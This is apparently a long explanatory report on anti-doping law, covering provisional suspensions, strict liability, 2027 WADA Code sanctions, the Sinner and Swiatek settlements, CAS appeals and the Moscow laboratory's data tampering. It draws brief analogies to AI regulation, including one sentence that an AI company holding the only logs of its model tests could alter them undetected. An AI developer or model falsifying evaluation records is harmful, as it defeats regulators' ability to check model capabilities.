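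The 2027 definition of "likely" implies a value for *k* as well. Suppose an organization lifts a suspension whenever the athlete has at least a 40 percent chance of avoiding a ban. It then suspends only athletes who are more than 60 percent likely to be banned, which implies that it considers wrongly keeping an athlete out 1.5 times as bad as wrongly letting one in. WADA has not put a number on "likely", and the same ratio would hardly suit both a minor meeting and an Olympic final. Regulators would face a similar choice when deciding whether to hold back an AI model while its developer disputed a capability finding.

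### How long athletes wait

A mistake about a provisional suspension does more harm the longer the main case takes. WADA's 2021 standard for results management sets a target of six months from notification to a first decision, except in complex cases or where the organization did not cause the delay. Ikeda's first tribunal met that target, counting from his charge. Rhonex Kipruto waited about a year for his first decision, and Tara Moore was suspended for almost 19 months before a tribunal cleared her. The Italian tennis player Jannik Sinner was suspended twice in 2024, for only days each time. Contested cases like these probably take longer than most, so they are a poor guide to the typical wait.

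The committee that lifted Valieva's suspension in one day then took about 11 months to decide whether she had committed a violation. The 2021 Code allows an organization to offer a fast full hearing instead of a provisional one. No full hearing could have tested her explanation properly in the week before she skated, but one in the spring of 2022 could have shortened the wait for everyone whose result depended on hers. A fast hearing would also help an athlete in Moore's position, who has a serious explanation but cannot get her suspension lifted. If an organization wants to keep such an athlete out, it should have to hear her case within a few months or let her compete until it does.

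## Strict liability, graded sanctions and settlements

Once the federation proves that the steroid was in the runner's urine, it has proved that she broke a rule. Under Article 2.1.1 of the Code, athletes must make sure that no prohibited substance enters their bodies. The federation does not have to show that she meant to take the steroid, was careless, or even knew about it. Lawyers call this strict liability. Her intentions and the care she took matter only when the panel sets the length of her ban, which for a steroid can range from zero to four years or more.

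After a violation, she loses her result in the race even if she gets no ban and can prove that a rival spiked her drink. She normally also loses any later results up to the start of her suspension, unless the panel thinks this would be unfair.

### Arguments for and against strict liability

The main argument for the rule is practical. The federation has only a urine sample, while the athlete knows what she took and who gave it to her. A doper and a clean athlete will both say they don't know how the drug got there. If the federation had to prove intent, a doper could often escape by saying nothing. Alberto Contador's panel thought he had probably swallowed clenbuterol by accident. Requiring intent would have cleared him, along with any doper whose story nobody could disprove.

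Strict liability also protects the other runners, who raced against someone with a steroid in her body, whether or not she knew it was there. This is a better reason for taking away her result than for banning her, and it is a weak one if the amount was too small to help her.

In *The Anti-Doping Dilemma*, Patel, Haberlin-Chambers and Brecker set out the objection that athletes can be punished without intending to do anything wrong. They describe a professional boxer who received a four-year ban despite arguing that the drug had not been taken deliberately. They blame strict liability, but that rule only established the violation. The length of the ban presumably came from a separate rule, which requires athletes who test positive for certain drugs to prove that they did not intend to dope. A sport could keep strict liability and still require the federation to prove intent before imposing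 a long ban, as federations already must for some drugs.

Nobody knows how many innocent athletes the rule catches. WADA reviewed about 3,000 cases a year between 2021 and 2024, and on average fewer than 19 a year, or about one in 160, ended with a finding that the athlete bore no fault. But most athletes can obtain this finding only if they show where the drug came from, so the figure leaves out innocent athletes who never find out.

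### How panels set the length of a ban

Under WADA's 2027 Code, the panel first sets a starting ban based on the type of drug. For a non-specified substance, such as the runner's steroid, the ban starts at four years, and she has to show that she did not dope intentionally to shorten it. For a specified substance, such as salbutamol, it starts at two years, and the federation has to prove intent to raise it to four.

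"Intentional" violations include both deliberate cheating and cases where an athlete knew there was a significant risk of breaking the rules and plainly ignored that risk.

If the violation was not intentional, the panel considers how careful the athlete was. It can find "no significant fault" if she was careless but not seriously so, or "no fault" if she could not have suspected anything even with the utmost caution. The panel considers factors such as her experience and how much risk she should have noticed. It cannot shorten the ban on the grounds that she would lose a lot of money, is near the end of her career, or would miss an important part of the season.

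| Outcome for a first violation, 2027 Code | Non-specified substance | Specified substance |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 years | 2 years |
| Intentional | 4 years, unless the athlete disproves intent | 4 years, if the organization proves intent |
| Athlete shows that use was unrelated to sport performance | 3 years, if she cannot disprove intent but shows the source | 3 years, if the organization proves intent |
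| Not intentional | 2 years, if the athlete shows the source | 2 years |
| No significant fault | 1 to 2 years, or a reprimand to 2 years for a contaminated source | A reprimand to 2 years |
| No fault | No ban | No ban |

Suppose the runner proves that the steroid came from a vitamin pill whose label did not mention it. If the dose and timing fit the laboratory's result, she has probably also shown that she did not dope intentionally, which cuts her ban to two years. If she researched the brand carefully and declared the pill when she gave her sample, the panel might find no significant fault and reduce the ban to a few months or a reprimand.

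She would probably be found at least partly at fault. A WADA comment rules out "no fault" for contaminated supplements because athletes have been warned about them. The comment also rules out "no fault" if the athlete's own doctor or trainer gives her a drug without telling her, or if her spouse or coach spikes her food. Sabotage by a competitor can qualify as "no fault".

Panels can lengthen a ban by up to two years for aggravating circumstances, such as a sophisticated doping scheme. Children under 16 and recreational athletes can get a reduced sanction for low fault without showing where the drug came from. The 2027 edition sets a two-month ban for athletes who had a genuine medical need for a drug but did not get permission to use it, if they met all the medical criteria for permission except that a permitted treatment might have worked.

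### What the 2027 Code changes

The final Code omits some of the proposed changes. WADA's *2027 Code & IS Update Process*, a summary of the first draft, describes a three-year ban for athletes who had been reckless but had not doped intentionally. Most athletes who answered a 2025 WADA survey supported shorter bans for recklessness, but the final Code has no category for it.

The three-year ban instead applies to athletes who took a drug for reasons unrelated to sport. A runner who knowingly took a steroid to look better at her wedding might qualify. A runner who took an unfamiliar powder to run faster, knowing it might well contain a steroid, would still face a four-year ban.

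Another change closes a gap in the rules on contamination. The 2021 Code allowed anything from a reprimand to a two-year ban for athletes who had used a contaminated product. According to Bird & Bird, athletes contaminated in other ways had to prove no fault or receive at least 12 months. An athlete who swallowed a contaminated pill could therefore receive a reprimand, while an equally careful athlete who touched someone who had used a steroid cream could be banned for a year.

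The 2027 Code replaces "Contaminated Product" with "Contaminated Source", which also covers food, drink and contact with people or objects. The source must still have been unforeseeable. A medicine or supplement counts only if neither its label nor "a reasonable artificial intelligence or comparable search" would have revealed the drug. Food counts only if the athlete had no warning or other reason to suspect contamination, which may exclude someone who ate beef in a country known for contaminated meat.

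The new Article 10.2.1.3 helps athletes who cannot find the source. If reliable scientific evidence shows that the result was incompatible with intentional use, the panel may impose two years instead of four. WADA gives the example of a tiny amount of a drug combined with breakdown products showing that the athlete took it very recently. Another example is a tiny amount combined with earlier or later samples showing that it was not left over from a larger dose.

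The article is presented as a concession, but it raises the standard of proof for athletes. CAS panels had already accepted that an athlete could in theory disprove intent without identifying the source, and the general rule required her to do so only on a balance of probability. She now has to meet the federations' own standard, comfortable satisfaction. WADA also discounts the evidence that athletes most often have. Past negative tests, lack of a motive and character witnesses are not enough, hair tests are unlikely to help, and the 2027 Code rules out lie-detector tests altogether. Tara Moore relied on much the same kinds of evidence.

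Contador would have had a better argument, because he tested clean the day before his positive test and the positive reading was very low. He would still have had to rule out WADA's transfusion theory, and if he had done so, he would have received two years, the same ban CAS gave him. Panels cannot reduce a ban under this article any further, even for an athlete they believe was blameless. The text of the article takes precedence over a chart at the back of the Code that suggests they can.

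A two-year ban seems hard to justify when a panel is comfortably satisfied that the athlete did not dope on purpose. The best argument for the ban is that she may still have been seriously careless, for example by taking an untested supplement. But a panel could weigh that possibility in each case, as it does for other unintentional violations.

### Discounts and case resolution agreements

Athletes can also avoid a hearing. Under the 2027 Code, an athlete who admits the violation and accepts all the proposed consequences within 20 days of being charged has the proposed ban reduced by 25 percent, or by one year if it is longer than four years. Lifetime bans are not reduced. The 2021 Code gave a one-year reduction, and only for bans of four years or more. The athlete does not need anyone's consent, but she gives up any other reduction of the proposed ban, including one for low fault.

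The discount would cut the runner's ban from four years to three. If a hearing could end only in a four-year ban or an acquittal, she would expect a shorter ban by fighting the charge only if her chance of acquittal was above 25 percent. A clean athlete who cannot explain her result may therefore do better by admitting something she did not do. This means sports bodies cannot safely treat every early admission as proof that the test was right, an argument Andrus Veerpalu's side made about the growth hormone test.

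A case resolution agreement is more flexible. The athlete admits the violation and must agree on the consequences with the anti-doping organization and WADA. They consider how serious the violation was, how much she was at fault and how quickly she admitted it. They can also backdate the ban to the day of the test, but she must serve at least half of it after accepting the sanction or starting a provisional suspension.

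The athlete has no right to a settlement. The organization and WADA can each refuse one, and no panel can review a refusal or the agreed terms. She can, however, ask to negotiate under a written agreement that, if the talks fail, neither side will use what the other revealed, so trying to settle carries little risk for her.

### Jannik Sinner and Iga Swiatek

Two tennis cases from 2024 show how much the outcome depends on the route. Jannik Sinner tested positive for traces of clostebol, an anabolic steroid, at the Indian Wells tournament in California in March and again eight days later. He explained that his fitness trainer had bought a spray containing clostebol over the counter in Italy, and that his physiotherapist had used it on a cut on his own finger and then massaged Sinner with bare hands.

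An independent tribunal accepted this explanation in August 2024 and found that Sinner bore no fault. Under Article 10.5 he received no ban, but he lost his prize money and ranking points from Indian Wells. WADA appealed the finding of no fault to CAS and asked for a ban of one to two years.

That range came from the 2021 rules. The spray was not a contaminated product, because it was meant to contain clostebol. CAS could have agreed that Sinner bore no fault and imposed no ban, or found some fault and imposed at least 12 months, with nothing in between.

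In February 2025, about two months before the CAS hearing, WADA announced a case resolution agreement that banned Sinner for three months. Article 10.8.2 of the 2021 Code, now Article 10.8, allowed the agreement, which also needed the consent of the ITIA, the tennis integrity agency that had brought the original case. WADA accepted that Sinner had not intended to cheat, had gained no advantage and had not known about the clostebol, but said he was responsible for his staff's negligence. It withdrew its appeal.

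Iga Swiatek tested positive in August 2024 for a trace of trimetazidine, the heart medicine also involved in Kamila Valieva's case. The source was contaminated melatonin, a sleep aid sold in Poland as a medicine. The ITIA put her fault at the lowest end of "no significant fault" and offered her a one-month ban, which she accepted in November. She had already served 22 days of it under a provisional suspension.

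Swiatek's one-month ban did not need a case resolution agreement. The melatonin was a contaminated product, so Article 10.6.1.2 allowed any sanction from a reprimand to a two-year ban. The ITIA needed only her acceptance. WADA did not have to approve the ban but could have appealed, and it announced in January 2025 that it would not.

If Sinner's case arose under the 2027 Code, it might fall under the same article as Swiatek's, because a contaminated source can include physical contact with another person. CAS could then impose a three-month suspension itself. WADA might still argue that the source was foreseeable, since the drug was listed on the spray's packaging and Sinner's staff could have read it.

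### Did famous players get better treatment?

Some players complained of unequal treatment. Novak Djokovic said after the Sinner agreement that most players thought the process was unfair, and that access to the best lawyers seemed to affect the outcome. Simona Halep, a former world number one, asked publicly why her case had gone so differently from Swiatek's. A tribunal had banned Halep for four years in 2023 over roxadustat, a drug that stimulates red blood cell production. In March 2024 CAS cut the ban to nine months, but by then she had been out of competition for about 17 months.

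WADA replied that it judged Sinner's case on its own unusual facts, not on how the public might react. The ITIA said much the same about Swiatek and added that she had taken a regulated medicine, whereas Halep had blamed a supplement. This distinction is reasonable because athletes have more reason to distrust supplements, and fault, by definition, depends on how much risk the athlete should have noticed.

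The length of Sinner's ban is also defensible. WADA agreed that he had not known about the clostebol, so twelve months would have been harsh, and WADA was already planning to change the rule that would have required a ban that long. An unknown player with the same evidence should have received the same offer.

Nobody outside can check whether she would have. Sinner could explain his result quickly because the people who had handled the spray worked for him, and he could afford experts to test the explanation. Moore's only explanation was a meal she could no longer examine. Even if WADA applied the same rules to both, a wealthy player with a large staff has a much better chance of identifying the source.

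The discretion in a case resolution agreement makes this worse, because a player who is refused one cannot ask a panel to compare her case with Sinner's. The dates of his ban also raised suspicion, because it ran from 9 February to 4 May 2025, between the Australian Open and the French Open, and he missed none of the four biggest tournaments. A panel may not shorten a ban to suit the sporting calendar, but no panel reviewed this agreement, so it is unclear whether the calendar influenced it.

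From 2027, each anti-doping organization must publish an annual list of its no-fault decisions, giving the sport, the drug and whether anyone appealed, but no names. WADA could publish a similar list of the agreements it accepts and refuses, with the drug, the claimed source and the length of the ban. This would show whether less famous athletes with similar evidence get similar offers.

### What a settlement leaves undecided

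Both sides had good reasons to settle Sinner's case. If losing meant a 12-month ban, accepting three months gave him a shorter expected ban whenever his chance of losing was above 25 percent. WADA avoided the risk that CAS would uphold the finding of no fault and give other athletes a ruling to rely on.

Because Sinner's case was settled, CAS did not rule on how far athletes are responsible for their staff. WADA's comment on "no fault" rules out that finding for an athlete whose doctor or trainer gives her a drug without telling her, but Sinner's physiotherapist contaminated him by accident. The tribunal thought Sinner could be blameless in those circumstances, and WADA disagreed. The next athlete contaminated by a massage can cite the tribunal's decision, and WADA can cite Sinner's acceptance of responsibility, but neither would bind a CAS panel. A private settlement between an AI developer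 and a regulator over a disputed capability finding would leave other developers with the same uncertainty.

The 2027 definition of a contaminated source helps decide the length of the ban, but not whether such an athlete is at fault at all. Fault matters even to an athlete who would receive only a reprimand, because a no-fault violation does not count as a first violation if she tests positive again within ten years. A violation with some fault normally counts, although the Code exempts violations that bring the special short bans for substances of abuse or genuine medical need.

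Suppose two runners each commit a second violation that would normally bring a four-year ban. The runner who was found to bear no fault for the first violation faces four years. The runner who served three months for theirs faces a ban ranging from four years and three months, the sum of the two bans, to eight years, twice the normal ban for the new violation.

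## Appeals to the Court of Arbitration for Sport and challenges to its legitimacy

If the runner rejects a settlement and loses at her first hearing, CAS is the last tribunal that will examine her laboratory results, because the courts above it seldom reconsider the facts. Athletes have therefore argued for more than 30 years about whether CAS is independent enough to make the final decision.

### How an appeal works

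When the runner appeals within her 21 days, she nominates one arbitrator and the federation nominates another. Under CAS's *Code of Sports-related Arbitration* (2025), the president of CAS's appeals division then appoints the panel's president after consulting the two arbitrators. If she doesn't name her arbitrator in time, CAS treats the appeal as withdrawn. The division president can also give the case to a single arbitrator, for example when little money is at stake.

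Both sides must choose their arbitrators from a list kept by CAS's governing council, the International Council of Arbitration for Sport (ICAS). Everyone on the list needs legal training, so a chemist who is an expert in the steroid test could not sit on the panel without it.

Because the panel hears the case afresh, the federation can add a new accusation if it arises from the same facts. The parties call their own experts, and the panel may appoint one too. If the three arbitrators cannot form a majority, the panel's president decides alone.

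WADA can also appeal, and often does. Recent awards listed on the CAS website include WADA appeals against the Finnish and Egyptian anti-doping agencies. In September 2025 CAS upheld appeals by WADA and World Athletics and banned the American sprinter Erriyon Knighton for four years. WADA's deadline falls after the runner's, so she might accept a short ban and then face a WADA appeal for a longer one. The Code then lets her cross-appeal and ask for an acquittal.

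The 2027 Code opens CAS to all athletes over provisional suspensions. It also lets an athlete below international level take her main case there after losing at a national appeal body. Under the 2021 edition, WADA and her international federation could appeal at that stage, but she normally could not. She will still need money, and probably a lawyer who works in French or English, because WADA requires one of those languages whenever it or an international federation is a party, unless those organizations agree to another.

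Under the second change, in Article 13.1.4, CAS may overturn WADA's own appealable decisions only if they were arbitrary, which in Swiss law usually means clearly untenable. This does not affect the runner's case, because her federation brought it. But a laboratory that appeals its suspension can no longer win just by persuading the panel that WADA made the wrong choice.

That standard is generous for an organization with so many powers. Walsh, McDermott and Bloodworth (2026) point out in *Public enough* that WADA writes the rules, advises on them, monitors compliance, brings appeals and makes decisions of its own, and that the Code often gives it discretion without specifying whose interests it must consider. They propose a public interest test like the one prosecutors apply, which would at least give a panel some reasoning to examine.

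### The Swiss court above CAS

CAS cases normally have their legal seat in Lausanne, even if the hearing takes place elsewhere. The losing side can therefore go to Switzerland's highest court, the Swiss Federal Tribunal, within 30 days. The court can annul an award on only five grounds:

- CAS formed the panel improperly;
- the panel was wrong about whether it had jurisdiction;
- it ruled on something nobody had asked for, or left a claim undecided;
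- it treated the parties unequally or denied them a proper chance to be heard;
- the award is incompatible with public policy.

A mistake about the evidence is not a ground for annulling an award. If a panel confused a specificity of 99.9 percent with one of 99.99, the Swiss Federal Supreme Court would normally have to accept the error. Violation of public policy is a ground, but the court has interpreted it narrowly. It first annulled an award for violating substantive public policy in 2012, in a case where FIFA had threatened the Brazilian footballer Matuzalem with an open-ended ban over a debt.

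Surveys of the court's decisions have found that fewer than one in ten challenges to international arbitration awards, in sport and elsewhere, succeed. The court did not examine whether the awards it left in place were correct, so the low success rate is not evidence that they were.

Parties can also ask the Swiss Federal Supreme Court to reopen a case because of facts discovered after the award. The Chinese swimmer Sun Yang did this after learning that the president of his panel had posted hostile tweets about Chinese people. The court annulled his eight-year ban in 2020, and a new panel replaced it with one of a little over four years.

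The American gymnast Jordan Chiles reopened her case with new evidence. CAS took away her bronze medal from the 2024 Olympics after finding that her coach had queried her score four seconds too late. The next day she obtained footage from a documentary crew that suggested the query was on time, but the panel had already announced its result and could not consider it (Mondaq's *Swiss Federal Supreme Court Grants Jordan Chiles Request For Review*). The Swiss Federal Supreme Court annulled the award on 23 January 2026 and sent the case back to CAS (Mondaq's *Swiss Supreme Court Upholds Request For Revision Of CAS Arbitration Award*).

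Chiles could use the footage because it already existed when the panel ruled. Swiss law does not allow a party to reopen a case with evidence created after the ruling. An athlete who takes a better medical test after the award is therefore in a much weaker position than one who finds an old video.

### Gundel and the separation from the Olympic committee

The International Olympic Committee (IOC) created CAS, which began work in 1984. The first serious test of its independence was the case of Elmar Gundel, a German rider punished by the equestrian federation after a drug test on his horse. In 1993 the Swiss court accepted CAS as a genuine arbitral tribunal, because the equestrian federation had no control over it. But the judges observed that the IOC financed CAS, could change its statutes and had considerable power over the choice of its members. They suggested that these links might be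 a problem if the IOC were a party to a case.

The sports bodies responded by creating ICAS in 1994 to run CAS and manage its finances. When two Russian skiers, Larisa Lazutina and Olga Danilova, challenged CAS in a dispute with the IOC, the Swiss court ruled in 2003 that CAS was now independent enough.

The separation is incomplete. Under CAS's *Code of Sports-related Arbitration* (2022), ICAS has 22 members. International federations appoint six, the association of national Olympic committees appoints four, and the IOC appoints four. These 14 choose four members to safeguard athletes' interests, and those 18 choose four independent members. Sports bodies therefore directly appoint 14 of the 22 members and influence the choice of the other eight.

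### Pechstein's 16 years in court

The German speed skater Claudia Pechstein mounted the longest challenge to CAS. The ISU, which governs speed skating as well as figure skating, banned her for two years in 2009 because of her blood values, without a positive drug test. She lost at CAS and at the Swiss court. In March 2010 German hematologists announced that a blood anomaly she had explained the values, according to Infobae's *Olympic Speedskater Loses Court Battle for ISU Damages*.

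She then sued the ISU in Munich for €4.4 million. The appeal court there ruled in January 2015 that her arbitration agreement was invalid under competition law (Dispute Resolution Germany). She could not skate professionally without signing it, and the judges thought sports organizations had too much influence over who became an arbitrator. CAS (2015) noted in reply that the court had not objected to compulsory arbitration as such.

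Germany's Federal Court of Justice reversed the decision in June 2016. It held that the agreement was valid and that German courts could not hear her claim, according to a summary by the ISU's lawyer (Keidel, in *German Federal Tribunal rejects Claudia Pechstein's claim for damages*).

Pechstein had also complained about Switzerland to the European Court of Human Rights, which can rule against states but cannot annul a CAS award. In 2018 the court found that she had not freely accepted arbitration, because her only alternative was to give up her profession. CAS therefore had to meet the standards of a fair trial. The judges decided by five votes to two that CAS was independent and impartial enough, even though sports bodies had real influence over the appointment of arbitrators. All seven agreed that CAS had violated her rights by refusing her a public hearing, and the court awarded her €8,000.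 CAS changed its rules so that an athlete in a disciplinary case can request a public hearing.

In July 2022 Germany's Constitutional Court published a decision in Pechstein's favor (ISU's *Claudia Pechstein case* (2022)). It found that the Federal Court of Justice had given too little weight to her right to a public hearing, so her damages claim went back to the court in Munich. In October 2024 the presiding judge there suggested a settlement. Pechstein and her father then took a specialized red-cell test at a Swiss hospital, which found that she had a mild form of dehydrated hereditary stomatocytosis, an inherited disorder. The ISU (2025) announced a settlement in March and recognized her sporting achievements, but did not say that the ban had been wrong.

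Her lawsuits won athletes public hearings, but no court ever decided whether she had doped after seeing the new medical evidence.

### Semenya and the depth of Swiss review

Caster Semenya's case was about eligibility rather than doping, but it also required CAS to judge contested science. Athletics' international federation required some women with differences of sex development to lower their testosterone to race at distances from 400 meters to a mile. Semenya, a South African who had won two Olympic titles at 800 meters, challenged the rule. CAS rejected her challenge by a majority in 2019, finding the rule discriminatory but necessary, reasonable and proportionate.

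The Swiss court briefly lifted the rule, then reinstated it, citing the "strict requirements and high thresholds" for suspending a CAS award (TRT World's *Semenya out of World Championships after Swiss court reverses reprieve*). It dismissed Semenya's appeal in 2020.

In July 2025 the Grand Chamber of the Strasbourg court ruled that Switzerland had violated Semenya's right to a fair hearing, because the Swiss court had not examined the award rigorously enough (Swissinfo's *La Suisse est condamnée dans l'affaire Semenya*). The Grand Chamber did not decide whether the testosterone rule was lawful, and it dropped a smaller chamber's 2023 finding that she had suffered discrimination.

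The Swiss court must therefore look harder at cases in which an athlete had no choice about arbitration and her personal rights are at stake, though it is unclear how much harder. Lucien Valloni, a Swiss lawyer who specializes in these challenges, told Goal that the grounds for challenging an award under Swiss law remain extremely narrow, and that the main uncertainty is how closely the European Court of Human Rights will look. Semenya's victory did not discourage sports bodies from regulating eligibility. In March 2026 the IOC announced that it would bring back genetic sex testing from the 2028 Olympics (Bluewin's *Les tests de féminité, «manque de respect envers les femmes»*).

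### Seraing and the courts of the European Union

The Belgian football club RFC Seraing sold an investment company a share in the future value of some players, which FIFA prohibits. FIFA fined the club and barred it from signing players. CAS and then the Swiss court upheld the sanctions. When the club argued in Belgium that FIFA's rules broke EU law, the Belgian courts treated the CAS award as final.

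The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, disagreed on 1 August 2025. It explained in a press release, *Football* (2025), that sports bodies generally impose arbitration on athletes and clubs, so national courts in the EU must be able to review CAS awards in depth for consistency with EU public policy, including competition law and freedom of movement. Those courts must also be able to grant temporary relief, award damages and order an infringement to stop, and they must ignore any national law or sports rule that prevents this.

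The ruling matters for doping because the same court had already held, in a 2006 case brought by the swimmers David Meca-Medina and Igor Majcen, that anti-doping rules are subject to competition law and that a threshold or penalty could be excessive. The swimmers lost because they had not shown that the limit for nandrolone was too low. An athlete working in the EU who loses at CAS could now make a similar argument in a national court, but she would have to challenge the rule itself. The ruling doesn't entitle her to a third hearing on whether the laboratory misread her sample.

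UEFA, European football's governing body, changed its statutes to allow CAS cases to have their legal seat in Dublin from 1 July 2026, so that the Irish High Court can review the awards and refer questions to the EU court (McCann FitzGerald's *Dublin Expected As The Venue For CAS Sports Arbitrations After UEFA Reform* (2026)).

A closer review does not necessarily favor the athlete. Geo Super's *Belgian court rejects Royal Antwerp challenge of homegrown player rules* reports that a Brussels court recently checked a Belgian arbitration award, not one from CAS, against EU law and upheld football's quotas for locally trained players.

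Wolters Kluwer's *The CJEU's Judgment in RFC Seraing v. FIFA* argues that the judgment weakens the finality of sports awards. If courts in different EU countries disagree about a rule, athletes in the same race could have different rights, which the Code and CAS exist to prevent. The CJEU can limit this problem by answering questions from national courts, and athletes should not have to give up the protection of competition law for the sake of uniform results.

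### The remaining objections to CAS

Judges in Munich, Strasbourg and Luxembourg have all accepted that athletes do not freely choose CAS. FIFA's statutes, quoted in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Royal Football Club Seraing SA v Fédération internationale de football association (FIFA)* (2025), ban recourse to ordinary courts, even for temporary measures, with few exceptions, and require more than 200 national associations to impose the same ban. The best defense of compulsory arbitration is that voluntary arbitration would not work, because a doper would refuse it and choose a slow or friendly court at home while her rivals waited for the result. This justifies having one compulsory tribunal, but the tribunal cannot then cite the athletes' consent as proof that it is fair. The same would be true of an AI tribunal that developers had to accept before selling their models.

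The way CAS appoints arbitrators is harder to defend. Each side chooses one arbitrator, so the panel's president often decides a close case. The division president, whom ICAS elects, appoints the panel's president. CAS has made some improvements. It no longer reserves three fifths of its list for people proposed by sports bodies, it forbids its arbitrators to act as lawyers in other CAS cases, and the division president must now consider turnover when appointing panel presidents. Athletes could still reasonably ask to choose half of ICAS's members.

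Federations and WADA also appear before CAS repeatedly, while most athletes appear once. A federation's lawyers know which arbitrators tend to agree with them, and an arbitrator who wants more work has a reason not to annoy the parties who appear most often. WADA's success rate cannot show whether this influences arbitrators, because WADA reviews thousands of decisions and appeals only the few it thinks are wrong, so it should win often even before a neutral panel. Sports bodies do lose some cases. On 30 October 2026, for example, CAS ordered the ice hockey federation to readmit Russian teams because the federation had too little evidence for its security concerns (CAS, 2026).

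CAS publishes its decisions unevenly. Its rules require it to release the award, a summary or a press release, unless both sides agree to keep everything confidential. It can therefore issue only a press release, which leaves the runner's lawyer unable to look up the arguments in the award. CAS also does not allow dissenting opinions. When one of Tara Moore's CAS arbitrators disagreed with the other two, the reasons were not published, whereas one of Floyd Landis's first three arbitrators explained publicly why he thought the laboratory's work unreliable. CAS presumably bans dissents to protect arbitrators from pressure by the parties who nominated them, but it could publish them without names.

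### Lawyers and contested science

The lawyers on CAS panels have been good at noticing when one side's evidence is inadequate. They found the gaps in WADA's growth hormone data in Andrus Veerpalu's case, and they distinguished Koki Ikeda's detailed medical evidence from Rhonex Kipruto's, which did not meet the diagnostic criteria. Lawyers in every kind of case ask what was measured, what was left out, and where the records are.

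The court's panels have been less reliable at deciding what a weakness in the evidence meant. In Semenya's case, the majority doubted the evidence that high testosterone gave an advantage in the 1,500 meters and the mile. It still upheld the rule for those distances and suggested that the federation wait before applying it to them, but the federation did not wait.

Pechstein's case is the most troubling. The panel in 2009 ruled out a blood disorder as the explanation for her values. In 2015 five medical experts consulted by the German Olympic federation independently concluded that the evaluation behind the judgment was wrong, according to the Sports Integrity Initiative. The Swiss test ten years later supports their conclusion. A mild disorder may not explain all her readings, so it does not prove that she was clean, but a panel with the same evidence today could hardly call an innocent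 explanation remote.

Scientists sitting as arbitrators would not necessarily have done better, since nobody had made the diagnosis when the panel ruled. An independent hematologist appointed by the panel might have warned it how much was still unknown about inherited red-cell disorders. Pechstein most needed a way to return with new evidence.

Anti-doping organizations can already revisit old cases when the science improves. Under Article 17 of the Code, they have ten years from an alleged violation to notify an athlete, so they can retest stored urine with better instruments and bring a case that was impossible at the time. CAS could give athletes the same ten years to reopen an award when medical knowledge improves. Pechstein's 2025 test would have come too late, but she could have used the 2010 diagnosis to reopen her case while she was still serving her ban.

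## When a national body controls the evidence: the Moscow laboratory and the Chinese swimmers

The runner's rivals can win a doping case only if a laboratory reports what it finds and an anti-doping organization acts on the report. The Moscow laboratory hid positive results for years. In China, the laboratory reported 28 positives from a single swimming competition, but the national agency decided not to bring any cases.

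### The Moscow scheme

In December 2014 the German broadcaster ARD aired claims of organized doping in Russia from the runner Yuliya Stepanova and her husband Vitaly, who had worked for Russia's national anti-doping agency, RUSADA. Grigory Rodchenkov, who had run the Moscow laboratory and the one at the Sochi Olympics, moved to the United States and in 2016 described the scheme to the New York Times. WADA then asked Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor, to investigate, and he published two reports that year.

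McLaren described two methods. The everyday one worked at the screening stage, before a result became official. When a screening test in Moscow found a drug, the laboratory told the sports ministry, where a deputy minister decided whether to protect the athlete. If he chose "save", the laboratory reported the sample to WADA as negative and changed its records to match. If he chose "quarantine", it continued the normal analysis. WADA was unlikely to detect this with its test samples, because the laboratory could measure accurately and falsified results only for chosen athletes.

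The method would not work at the Sochi Olympics because foreign experts were in the laboratory. McLaren found that staff passed bottles at night through a hole in the wall to a room outside the secure area. Officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, had learned to open the supposedly tamper-proof caps. The staff replaced the urine with clean urine that the athlete had given months earlier, adjusted it with salt or water to match the density recorded at collection, and put the bottles back before morning.

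McLaren concluded that more than 1,000 Russian athletes had taken part in such cover-ups or benefited from them.

### Why most of the Sochi athletes won their appeals

Strict liability depends on a positive sample, and the swaps had left these athletes with clean ones. The IOC therefore had to accuse them of urine substitution, which is a prohibited method, or of taking part in the cover-up. It disqualified 43 Russians and barred them from the Olympics for life.

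CAS decided 39 of their appeals on 1 February 2018. It overturned 28 of the decisions for lack of evidence. In the other 11 cases it found a violation but reduced the lifetime ban to exclusion from the 2018 Winter Games. It said its task was to judge 39 individuals, not to rule on whether a scheme existed.

Alexander Legkov, who had won the 50-kilometer cross-country ski race in Sochi, was among the 28. His name was on the "Duchess list" of athletes who Rodchenkov said were taking his cocktail of three steroids dissolved in alcohol. But Rodchenkov had not given Legkov the cocktail himself or seen him take it. Scratches inside a bottle cap could suggest that somebody had opened the bottle, but they could not show what the athlete had known or done.

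The IOC did better when the athlete's own sample contained physical evidence. The urine of the bobsledder Alexander Zubkov held more salt than a human body can produce, so someone must have added it. The clean urine in his bottle had to have come from him, which made it hard to believe he knew nothing.

The Duchess list would be strong evidence against each person on it if nearly all of them had doped, but nobody could measure that share without relying on Rodchenkov's word. The rulings therefore seem right on the evidence, although they probably cleared some athletes who had doped. The IOC still declined to invite the cleared athletes to the 2018 Games, and CAS upheld the refusal days later because the athletes had no right to an invitation.

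### Two copies of one database

The Moscow laboratory's own records held better evidence. The laboratory logged each sample's code, tests and results in a database called a laboratory information management system, or LIMS, and its instruments stored the raw data behind each result. In October 2017 a whistleblower gave WADA a 2015 copy of the database. WADA wanted the original database and the raw data to build cases, but Russian investigators had sealed the laboratory that held them.

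WADA declared RUSADA non-compliant in 2015. In September 2018 it reinstated the agency on condition that Russia hand over the Moscow laboratory's data by 31 December. A WADA team copied the data in January 2019, after the deadline.

Investigators then compared the two copies. If the 2015 copy recorded a steroid in a sample, the 2019 copy should have had the same entry, with a matching raw data file. Hundreds of suspicious results were missing from the 2019 copy, and someone had deleted or altered many of the files behind them. Forensic experts from the University of Lausanne also found that someone had set computer clocks back to make recent changes look old. Some deletions dated from 2016 or 2017, but others were from December 2018 and January 2019, after Russia had agreed to give WADA the data.

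The 2019 copy also contained messages that were not in the earlier one. They appeared to show Rodchenkov and his colleagues planning to extort money from athletes. WADA concluded that someone had invented the messages to support Russia's claim that Rodchenkov was the real culprit.

Without the leaked copy, investigators might still have noticed traces of tampering on the disks, but they would have struggled to tell which athletes' results were missing. An AI company that holds the only logs of its model tests could alter them in the same way, and an outsider would need an earlier copy to find out.

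### Why four years became two

In December 2019 WADA's Executive Committee proposed four years of penalties. These would have barred Russia from hosting major championships or sending teams under its flag, and its athletes could have competed only as neutrals who had shown they had no part in the scheme. RUSADA disputed the penalties, so the case went to a CAS panel (CAS 2020/O/6689).

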